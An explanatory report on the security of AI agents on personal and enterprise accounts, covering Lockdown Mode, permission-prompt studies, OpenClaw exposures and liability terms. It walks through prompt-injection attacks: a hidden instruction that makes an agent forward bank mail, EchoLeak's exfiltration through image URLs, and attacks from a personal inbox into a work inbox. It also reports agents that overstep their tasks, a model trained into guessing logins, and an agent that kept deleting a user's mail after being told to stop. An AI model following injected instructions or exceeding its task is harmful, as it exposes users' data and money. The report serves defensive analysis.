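Training can encourage this kind of mistake. While Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1, some practice tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related behavior then appeared in tasks outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs.

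OpenAI tests for errors such as unauthorized purchases and lost data. It found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take such harmful actions, but did not find that Astra avoids them entirely.

Scanning for hidden instructions doesn't help with these mistakes, because hidden instructions don't cause them. Checking the agent's actions can help if the mistake clearly departs from the user's request, such as when the agent buys something after being asked only to compare prices. A check is less likely to catch an agent that deletes the wrong folder when asked to delete old files. In that case, a backup would protect the user better than any defense against prompt injection.

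## Are individuals less protected than employees on managed accounts?

Suppose three people ask their agents to look up a garden center's opening hours, and the center's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest message from the user's bank. One person is a subscriber at home, one is a landscaper at a five-person firm on a small-team plan, and one is an office manager at a large company on an enterprise plan. All three agents can read and send email.

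People no longer need an expensive plan to connect a mailbox to an AI system. In October 2026 OpenAI let people on every ChatGPT plan, including Free, connect iCloud Mail and search their inboxes, although it didn't mention sending messages in its announcement.

### One poisoned page, three accounts

All three can limit the danger before the agent opens the page. The subscriber can leave her mailbox disconnected. If the landscaping firm uses Claude on a Team plan, its owner can also restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites. But the extension is on by default, and there is no list of approved sites until the owner writes one. The large company can restrict sites too, and it can deny the extension to particular roles, which Anthropic allows only on Enterprise plans. A site list may not help much here, since a landscaping firm would probably approve a garden center.

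Once the agent reads the hidden line, the type of account makes little difference. All three users depend on how well the developer trained the model and on any scanning for hidden instructions.

The accounts differ more when the agent tries to forward the message. At home and in the small firm, the last safeguard is usually an automated check or a request for the user's approval. A company can also set limits that don't depend on anyone's judgment at the time. For the workspace agents that teams share, administrators choose which actions each app allows and can restrict the details an action accepts, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). For example, an administrator might allow messages only to colleagues, if the email app supports it. By default, a person also has to approve any action that changes something, though whoever builds the agent can loosen this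 requirement.

If the message gets out, the subscriber could find it in her Sent folder, but she has no particular reason to look. In an attack that Dziemian and colleagues illustrated, the agent gave its user a harmless email summary while it carried out the attacker's instructions. The landscaper is no better off, because OpenAI provides compliance logs to Enterprise and education customers but not to firms on ChatGPT Business.

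At the large company, the logs record each request that a workspace agent makes to a connected app, and OpenAI says 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. That is too late to stop the message, but a security team watching the logs could find it the same day and check whether other agents had sent anything similar.

Nobody can take back an email that an attacker has read. The subscriber and the firm's owner can each disconnect their mailbox and call their bank, and the owner may also have to warn clients if the message included their details. The company can cut off the email app for everyone while it investigates. OpenAI advises administrators to plan, before rolling agents out widely, how they would reverse an agent's changes and respond to incidents.

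| Stage | Subscriber at home | Five-person firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent opens the page | She can leave her mailbox disconnected | The owner can also list approved sites on Claude Team | Administrators can also set limits by role |
| When it reads the hidden line | The developer's model and scanning | The same | The same |
| When it tries to send the message | Her approval or an automated check | The employee's approval or an automated check | Also company-wide limits on actions |
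| Who might notice | The subscriber, by luck | The employee or owner, by luck | The security team, if it watches the logs |
| Who can limit the damage | The subscriber and her bank | The owner and the bank | The security team, with records of what the agent did |

The five-person firm may be in the worst position. Like a large company, it holds other people's information, such as clients' addresses, invoices and gate codes. But it has only a few more controls than the subscriber, and probably nobody whose job is to use them, so the owner would have to learn about site lists while also doing the planting work.

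### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits how data can leave ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and its plans for universities, healthcare providers and teachers. On 4 June, 111 days later, it began extending the mode to free and paid personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business.

Enterprise customers had access to ChatGPT agent for 189 days before they got Lockdown Mode, and Plus and Pro subscribers had access for 322 days before they got it.

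OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting changes:

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't let it access the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, but can use files the user uploads |
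| Memory, uploads, shared chats and training settings | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Images are a risk because an image's web address can contain stolen data, which reaches the attacker when the image loads. The exception for Codex matters because programmers could turn on Lockdown Mode and wrongly assume it also covers their coding agent.

On personal and Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections. On managed accounts, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and turning on Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disconnect apps. OpenAI recommends against allowing changes that an attacker might be able to see. An administrator who left email sending on anyway could expose an employee to the garden center attack even in Lockdown Mode, while an individual subscriber using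 the mode would probably be safe from it.

Protections are easier to enforce on managed accounts. An administrator can assign a whole group to a Lockdown Mode role, and its members stay in that role until a workspace owner removes them. On ChatGPT Business and personal accounts, each user turns the mode on and can switch it off for a single chat. A user may well switch it off when a website won't load, perhaps on a page that contains an attack.

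At the February launch, OpenAI described Lockdown Mode as "not necessary for most users" and meant it for a small group of people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. When the mode reached personal accounts, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, similarly recommended it for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle (quoted in Willison, 2026).

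OpenAI's view is reasonable for somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, since Lockdown Mode would remove many useful features to prevent an unlikely attack. But Stuckey's description also fits many people without an administrator, such as a freelance journalist protecting a source or a therapist in private practice. These people had to wait 111 days longer for the mode than an executive at a large company did. Subscribers also can't use ChatGPT's connection to their financial accounts in Lockdown Mode.

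Willison welcomed the mode, but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

On 13 February, individuals received a warning rather than the control given to organizations. OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on some features, explaining that the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address the features' risks and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* had criticized the launch of ChatGPT agent on similar grounds, because OpenAI described its safeguards but left the trade-offs to the user.

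### Can people supervise an agent?

Many safeguards on personal accounts depend on the user to answer a question or watch the agent. Willison has objected to asking ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions. Research on how people supervise agents mostly supports him, although much of it concerns programmers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently consider some requests carefully. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands.

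Anthropic also tested how well people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

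The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to take a risky action that went beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

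People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same Anthropic research. The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

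That strategy works only if something looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it. A successful prompt injection is more like the hidden mistakes, because the user still gets the opening hours she asked for.

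*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on people outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the requests that went too far. Twelve of them let the agent read private messages, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

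Some of these people may have liked the agent's ideas. Thirty of the 34 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The actions also weren't attacks by an outsider, so the study doesn't measure how often people would approve a prompt injection. It does show that approval requests often fail to keep an agent within its task, even when they describe the action in plain language.

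Yan also tested standing rules, which resemble the Custom Rules that users can write for dots. Another 35 participants set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule let the agent do this always, never or only with permission. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group blocked fewer such actions than the people who had to decide on everything.

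Supervision helps in some settings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as preselected options and hidden information. Agents avoided more of these tricks with a person supervising than they did alone. But supervising was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention, and the person and agent together still fell for some of the designs.

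Employees have the same limits on their attention as subscribers. An office manager who has approved 60 harmless requests is no more likely than a subscriber to read the next one carefully, but a company doesn't have to rely on one person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which their oversight matters most. As one remedy, it suggests that institutions have another person review important actions, which a subscriber who lives alone can't easily arrange.

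Individuals can set limits on an agent in advance. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they restricted agents beforehand and planned work with them, as well as watching them and checking the results. Someone who disconnects her mailbox before asking about opening hours doesn't need to spot the attack, though she does need to know that access to the mailbox creates the danger.

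### OpenClaw

The largest set of measurements of agents running without central management comes from OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers or rented servers and connect to email, calendars and messaging apps. By default, its control page accepts connections only from the computer running the agent. Users are supposed to set up an encrypted connection to reach the page from elsewhere, but in early 2026 many put it on the public internet instead.

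Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, searched for pages whose titles contained either of the agent's former names. Outsiders could find these pages, but most of the installations still required an access token, which works like a password.

About a week later, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported. It also checked for known flaws and flagged 12,812 installations that an attacker might be able to take over remotely, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

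The share of vulnerable installations is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine put it at 63%, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gave 35.4%. SecurityScorecard updated its count every 15 minutes while the number of installations was growing quickly, which may explain some of the difference.

Other counts vary even more because they measure different things. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found just over 900 installations with no login protection. *ASTELD* (2026), which collected other researchers' figures in the spring, reports more than 500,000 installations facing the internet, of which over 15,000 were directly exploitable. The two smaller figures are closer to the number of people who had a problem than the 500,000, which indicates how many could have had one.

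OpenClaw users also faced malicious add-ons. Add-ons, called skills, are files and code that give the agent new abilities, and anyone could publish them on a site called ClawHub. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there in early February and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026). Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. A typical one looked like a useful tool, such as a YouTube summarizer, but came with instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

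By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analyzed.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) assembled a dataset of 67,453 skills from the end of May. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that three scanning tools rarely agreed about them. Of the skills marked as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and just 0.69% by all three. A user who checks a skill with one tool could therefore get a false alarm or miss a real threat.

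The share of users who installed a malicious skill can also differ from the share of skills that were malicious. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads. If most malicious skills were obscure, far fewer than 12% of downloads would have been dangerous.

Keeping up with security fixes was another burden. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. A company can assign somebody to read them and update every machine, but at home the owner has to do it.

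OpenClaw is still limited evidence about ChatGPT or Claude subscribers. The counts don't separate individuals from companies, and at least 30% of the installations that Censys identified seemed to run on Alibaba's cloud service. Subscribers can't leave a dot's control page open to strangers in this way, because OpenAI runs the service. The developer handles some of the security work that OpenClaw users had to do themselves. OpenClaw is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody does that work than of the risks of a consumer plan.

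### Failures on managed accounts

Managed accounts also have serious weaknesses. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that many companies use with their email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email along with internal files and leak information through the address of an image that loaded automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

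Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. The companies' own controls weren't built to stop this attack, because the employee had permission to use Copilot and Copilot had permission to read the files. Customers depended on the supplier to find and fix the flaw, as individual subscribers do.

Some features of managed accounts create risks that a personal account doesn't have. When employees use an OpenAI workspace agent through Slack, it generally relies on a shared connection to other apps, because Slack can't pause to let each person sign in. An attacker who hijacked the agent could therefore reach anything the shared connection can, possibly including files that the employee using the agent can't open.

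A breach at a company can also harm many more people. Suppose a company's controls make an attack a tenth as likely to succeed, but its agent can read the details of 1,000 times as many people as a subscriber's agent. Each attempted attack on the company would still expose 100 times as many people on average. Most of them would be customers or patients who had no say in whether the company used an agent. This is a strong reason to make companies wait longer, even if each employee is better protected than a subscriber.

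Even with records, a company may not be able to work out what happened. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, at the time of its tests, developers and researchers were still building the tools teams need to trace why an agent misbehaved.

Individuals sometimes get new protections first. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team users from 14 August 2026, but left it optional for Enterprise so that administrators could review the change. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, again ahead of Enterprise. If auto mode catches far more dangerous actions than people do, Enterprise employees whose administrators hadn't turned it on were less protected than Pro subscribers.

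Anthropic has some evidence from real use that the choice between manual approval and auto mode matters. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

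Those figures compare ways of approving actions, not types of account. Neither Yan nor Dissanayake and colleagues compared individual and managed accounts, and the OpenClaw counts mix the two. None of this research shows whether individuals suffer more incidents than employees, or how large any difference is, so the case that individuals are less protected is based on the controls they lack.

### Who are the early subscribers?

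If the first people to use a new agent are experts, they may need a security team less than other subscribers do. There is little evidence about these early users, and most of it comes from the high prices of the plans that get agents first. Those prices suggest heavy use but don't show what subscribers know about security. Somebody who relies on an agent for work may also connect more valuable accounts to it.

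Technical skill also seems to help less than expected. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands did such work professionally, and OpenClaw's early users knew enough to install it, yet thousands of installations ended up exposed. Skilled people are more likely to know which limits to set before an agent starts, but they get as tired of prompts as everyone else once it is running.

Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to. She knew the risk and had asked for the right precaution, but the agent's software did nothing to enforce it.

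## Do consumer agents end up inside companies anyway?

Many individual subscribers have jobs. In a nationally representative survey by the research group Epoch AI, 58% of employed people who paid for their own AI subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free plans. A company that has turned agents off may therefore still have agents working on its data, under accounts that its security team doesn't manage.

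### Three routes to company data

Suppose a bookkeeper pays for ChatGPT Plus herself. Her employer has ChatGPT Enterprise but has opted out of dots. She wants an agent to chase unpaid invoices, and she could get her own agent to do it in three ways.

The simplest way for an employee to use a consumer agent at work is to open her personal workspace on her work laptop and upload work invoices to it. Her employer's compliance logs won't show this, because they cover only the company's workspace. To see it, the company needs another tool, such as a system that inspects employees' web traffic.

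A company with such a system can also block personal workspaces. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the company's network adds a list of approved workspaces to each request it sends to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocks all others. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a similar control for Claude. OpenAI's version works in the phone and desktop apps only on devices where the company has installed its own security certificates, and the company has to block logged-out use of ChatGPT separately. None of these controls apply if the bookkeeper photographs an invoice with her own phone and uses mobile data.

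The second way is to link her work mailbox to her personal ChatGPT account, which she can do from home. OpenAI's servers then fetch her mail from the mail provider, so the messages don't cross the company's network and the block on personal workspaces doesn't stop them. According to Notebookcheck, the Gmail permission lets ChatGPT read, compose and send messages.

The employer's first defense is its mail service. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a company's Google or Microsoft administrator may have to approve ChatGPT before employees can link their work accounts. But Microsoft's approval applies to OpenAI's whole application, so a company that approves it for its own ChatGPT workspace may also let employees link work mail to their personal ChatGPT accounts.

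OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a setting that closes this gap. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI's support team to stop people from linking accounts on the customer's email domain to outside workspaces. The restriction covers 29 apps, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a similar restriction for 21 services, which Claude Enterprise owners can turn on themselves.

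Neither setting disconnects accounts that employees have already linked. Anthropic doesn't notify administrators when it blocks an attempt, and it allows the connection if the other service doesn't reveal whose account it is. It describes the setting as protection against accidents, not against "deliberate data movement".

The third way is through a browser. If the bookkeeper is signed in to the company's accounting system, an agent in the same browser can use that session without a password or a linked account. The accounting system would record the agent's actions as hers. On 31 August 2026 OpenAI made its browser extension available in Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, so a company that had blocked it only in Chrome had four more browsers to check. The company can ban the extension only in browsers it manages.

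With signed-in browsing in ChatGPT Work, the bookkeeper would enter her work password in a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers rather than on the laptop. A company can prevent that by accepting sign-ins only from its own devices, but many small firms have never set this up.

### Work and personal accounts in one conversation

OpenAI now encourages people to use their personal and work accounts together. On 28 August 2026 it let users link several Google accounts to ChatGPT, "bringing your personal and work accounts into the same conversation". The feature covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. On 17 September OpenAI extended it to other plugins and to every plan, including Free.

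Connecting both personal and work accounts to ChatGPT is useful. Someone booking a dentist's appointment can have it check both calendars, and in a single conversation it can act through a personal Gmail account and use a work account for professional tasks, as 9to5Mac described.

An agent that reads both an employee's work inbox and private inbox also gives an attacker a path from one to the other. A company may filter its own mail carefully, but it has no control over what arrives in the private inbox. An attacker could send a message there with instructions for the agent to look for something in the work inbox.

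The settings that apply depend on whose workspace the conversation is in. In a company's workspace, administrators can use the Manage domains setting to list the email domains that members may link. They must do this separately for each app that offers it. If the list is empty, every domain is allowed, so an employee could link a private Gmail account to the company's workspace, provided the Gmail app is on. New apps are generally off by default for Enterprise but on for Business.

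A personal workspace has no ChatGPT administrator, so the employer has to rely on its mail administrator or ask OpenAI for a restriction that keeps work accounts out of personal workspaces. A company that wants complete separation needs both this restriction and Manage domains, which keeps private accounts out of the company's workspace. The company must verify its domain to get the restriction, but OpenAI warns that verification doesn't turn it on.

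Administrators could easily have missed the change. OpenAI's general release notes listed Enterprise as part of the August launch, but its Enterprise notes had no entry about linking several accounts.

On 30 October OpenAI began letting users of its phone apps stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts and switch between them. Each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings. An employee can use this to have a work agent and a personal agent on one phone without letting either read the other's mail.

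### How common is it?

The best-known count of a consumer agent in workplaces covers the first week of Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched on 21 October 2025. Cyberhaven's *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025) reported that at least one employee had downloaded Atlas at 27.7% of enterprises, but that downloads had reached only 1.7% of corporate Macs. The first figure is much higher because a single download is enough for a company to count.

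Cyberhaven sells software that tracks data on employees' computers, and advertised it in the same post. The company gave no sample size and counted downloads without showing how many people later used Atlas or which accounts they used. Employers may have approved some of the downloads, since Atlas was open to company workspaces from the start.

Cyberhaven also wrote that 67% of users in the technology sector had downloaded Atlas, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7% of Macs. It may have meant 67% of technology companies. It reported 62 times as many downloads for Atlas as for Perplexity's Comet, but that compares each browser in its own launch week. In the week Atlas launched, it had about ten times as many downloads as Comet.

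Broader data from 2026 reports shows that personal AI accounts are common at work:

- Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that 67% of people who used AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026).
- The security company Netskope found that 47% of people using generative AI at work used personal accounts, some of them alongside a company account, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. The data ran from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).
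- Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) counted conversations instead of people. It found that 47% took place under personal identities, rising to more than 60% for ChatGPT.

All three companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when employers worry about this. But they measured behavior on company systems rather than asking employees, and they agree that personal accounts make up a large share of AI use at work.

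Akamai's 47% probably understates use outside company plans, because some employees sign up for a personal plan with their work email address. Akamai puts conversations on these plans at 14.4%, but its text and chart are inconsistent about what that is a percentage of. Including them raises the total outside company plans to about 62% if the 14.4% is a share of all conversations, or about 55% if it is a share of only those under corporate identities.

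Another widely repeated figure, from Verizon's 2026 DBIR, covers employees' regular use of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". It rose from 15% to 45%, which includes use that employers had arranged and paid for. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), misleadingly announced this as a tripling in employees' use of unapproved AI.

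These studies mostly measure chatbot use, and they don't distinguish an employee who pastes a paragraph into a personal account from one whose agent can send email from her work account. Figures on browser extensions come a little closer to measuring agents. Security Point Break (2026) reports Verizon's finding that at the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions. In Akamai's data, 42% of AI extensions requested permission to run scripts in web pages, compared with 15% of all extensions. An extension with that permission may be an agent that clicks buttons or a writing assistant that corrects spelling.

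There is also some evidence of harm. Employees' unapproved AI was involved in 43% of incidents in IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. That figure doesn't separate agents from chatbots either.

### Blocking and moving accounts

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now. Companies could follow that advice fairly easily while agents came in separate programs such as Atlas and Comet. It became harder when OpenAI replaced Atlas with its ordinary desktop app and a browser extension. A company that blocks the desktop app's web address cuts off employees with Enterprise accounts too.

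Netskope found that nine in ten organizations blocked at least one generative AI app, but Gartner research suggests that employees have a strong reason to get around such bans. Diana Sanchez, an analyst in Gartner's human resources practice, said that 88% of employees with company AI also used personal AI tools for work, Dynamic Business reported. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the company's tools.

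Developers have also begun to close personal accounts that use a work email address. OpenAI's rule applies when a company adds an employee to its Enterprise workspace and her ChatGPT account uses an email domain the company has verified. Before she can enter the company's workspace, she must either move her personal data into it or export the data and deactivate her personal workspace.

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced a seven-day grace period during which an employee can keep using her personal workspace. Administrators can't extend this period or turn the requirement off, according to OpenAI's *Onboarding employees with existing ChatGPT accounts*. An export can take up to seven days to arrive, so an employee who requests one on the third day could miss the deadline.

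The move can also reduce the employee's privacy. She can't choose which chats to transfer, and afterward the company's access and retention policies apply to all of them. She can't move them back, and she may lose them if she leaves the job.

Anthropic lets Enterprise administrators claim existing personal accounts on the company's domain, including Pro and Max accounts, according to its *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain*. Employees can move whatever can be transferred into the company's workspace or start fresh.

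Small firms have few of these controls:

| Control | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block personal accounts on the company's network | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop employees linking work accounts to personal ones | No | On request | No | Yes |
| Deal with personal accounts that use a work address | The employee chooses whether to merge | The employee must move or deactivate | Can block new ones only | Can claim existing ones |

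Even on Enterprise plans, neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's claiming process affects an account under a private email address. Anthropic says so explicitly, and OpenAI recommends that employees use such an account for personal conversations. If the bookkeeper signed up for Plus with her private address, she keeps her personal workspace and her plan's agent features. She can still link her work mailbox to that workspace unless her employer has blocked that separately.

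### Does a late enterprise release protect companies?

Releasing an agent to companies later could protect them because most employees don't seek one out. Even after a much-publicized launch, Atlas was installed on fewer than one in 50 corporate Macs within a week, whereas a company that turns on an agent can offer it to its whole staff in a day.

Suppose 20 people at a company of 1,000 use personal agents for work. The company then turns on a managed agent. Ten of the 20 switch to it and 390 colleagues join them, giving it 400 users. The managed agent would have to be 40 times less likely to leak data, per user, for the company's total risk to stay the same. Good controls might achieve that against some attacks, but no published evidence shows an improvement of that size.

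On the other hand, a late release could push staff toward versions the company doesn't manage. In August, Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study that found workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Netskope also found that reliance on personal accounts had declined while companies were investing more in approved tools, as we would expect if employees used personal accounts partly because they had no approved alternative.

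But Gartner's 88% suggests that lack of access isn't the main cause, since those employees already had company AI and used personal tools anyway, often to save time. A delay of a few weeks or months in releasing an agent to companies is therefore probably a minor cause of personal AI use at work. Agents could turn out differently from chatbots, though, because an employee whose managed agent is already connected to her work email has less reason to set up another.

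The change to dots on 18 November 2026 offers a way to test whether late release pushes people toward personal agents. Dots came on by default at eligible Enterprise customers that day but stayed off at those that had opted out. If late release has this effect, work use of personal dots should have fallen afterward at the companies where dots came on, compared with those that had opted out. If it makes little difference, use should have changed similarly in both groups.

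Companies that opted out are probably more cautious in other ways, so researchers would need to compare how each group changed over time, not just its level. They would also need to account for OpenAI's migration rule, which removes some personal workspaces regardless of what the company decides about dots.

Network monitoring firms could supply only part of the data, since a dot works in the cloud and may never connect to the company's network. OpenAI could supply more, because it could count the personal workspaces that have dots and a linked mailbox on an Enterprise customer's domain. To learn whether companies are safer, it would also have to compare the total number of data leaks from personal and managed dots before and after the change.

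## Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Suppose a ChatGPT Plus subscriber in Ohio lets a dot sign in to her bank's website to pay her household bills. Text hidden on a web page gets past the dot's safeguards and makes it send $2,000 from her checking account to a criminal whom nobody can find. She can try to recover the money from her bank or from OpenAI. If the dot had bought something instead, she could also try the shop.

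### Terms of service

Under OpenAI's contract, the subscriber bears the loss first. The 13 November version of its *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what their dots do and for any transactions a dot makes for them. Users must set suitable limits, review the dot's actions, monitor their accounts and report any errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the new rules on 30 September, the day after OpenAI launched dots.

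Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents owe their users, compared the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four companies put the risk of relying on the AI on the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference.

The table compares the terms for individual subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's come mainly from its *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's from its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

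| Clause | OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | Google, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The user, for a dot's actions and payments (added in autumn 2026) | The user, for all actions Claude takes | The user, for activity on the account |
| Warranties (promises about quality) | Service comes "as is" | Service comes "as is" | Service comes "as is" |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
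| Indemnity (covering the developer's costs if an outsider sues it) | Businesses only | Every user | Businesses only |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with no class actions | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |

Anthropic's indemnity could be costly for subscribers. If a hijacked agent sent fraudulent emails to a subscriber's friends and one friend sued Anthropic, the contract would let Anthropic demand that the subscriber pay its legal fees. OpenAI wouldn't have that right against someone using ChatGPT for personal use.

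In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. OpenAI's subscribers can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, but few are likely to read the clause in time. Those who miss the deadline can still take an individual claim to a small claims court, which would suit a $2,000 loss.

### Business terms

Companies get better terms in some ways, but not for an agent's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend business customers against claims that the AI infringed someone else's intellectual property, but neither makes the same promise for a hijacked agent.

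OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, according to ConductAtlas. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented. It limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid over 12 months, with exceptions that included gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas still listed those exceptions in July 2026. OpenAI's US consumer terms contain no such exceptions, though the law may impose some.

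Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025, also have a 12-month cap and no general promise about quality. Unlike Anthropic's consumer terms, they require arbitration and rule out class actions, so on this point an individual subscriber has more rights against Anthropic than a company does.

Google is blunter with business customers. Its December 2025 terms for the business edition of *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do.

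OpenAI's business terms excluded all liability for beta services, and ConductAtlas found the same wording in July 2026. Companies that turned on dots during the September beta therefore had, on paper, a weaker claim than Pro subscribers, whose contract allowed damages up to the cap.

Large companies can negotiate changes to these terms before they sign. A five-person firm that buys ChatGPT Business online usually accepts them as they are.

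### The caps in dollars

These amounts are the most that a subscriber with a full year on the plan could recover for a $2,000 loss under each developer's US terms.

| Plan and monthly price | Cap | Part of the $2,000 above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | $240 | $1,760 |
| ChatGPT Pro, $100 | $1,200 | $800 |
| ChatGPT Pro, $200 | $2,400 | None |
| Claude Pro, $20 | $120 | $1,880 |
| Claude Max, $100 | $600 | $1,400 |
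| Claude Max, $200 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Google AI Pro, $20 | $240 | $1,760 |

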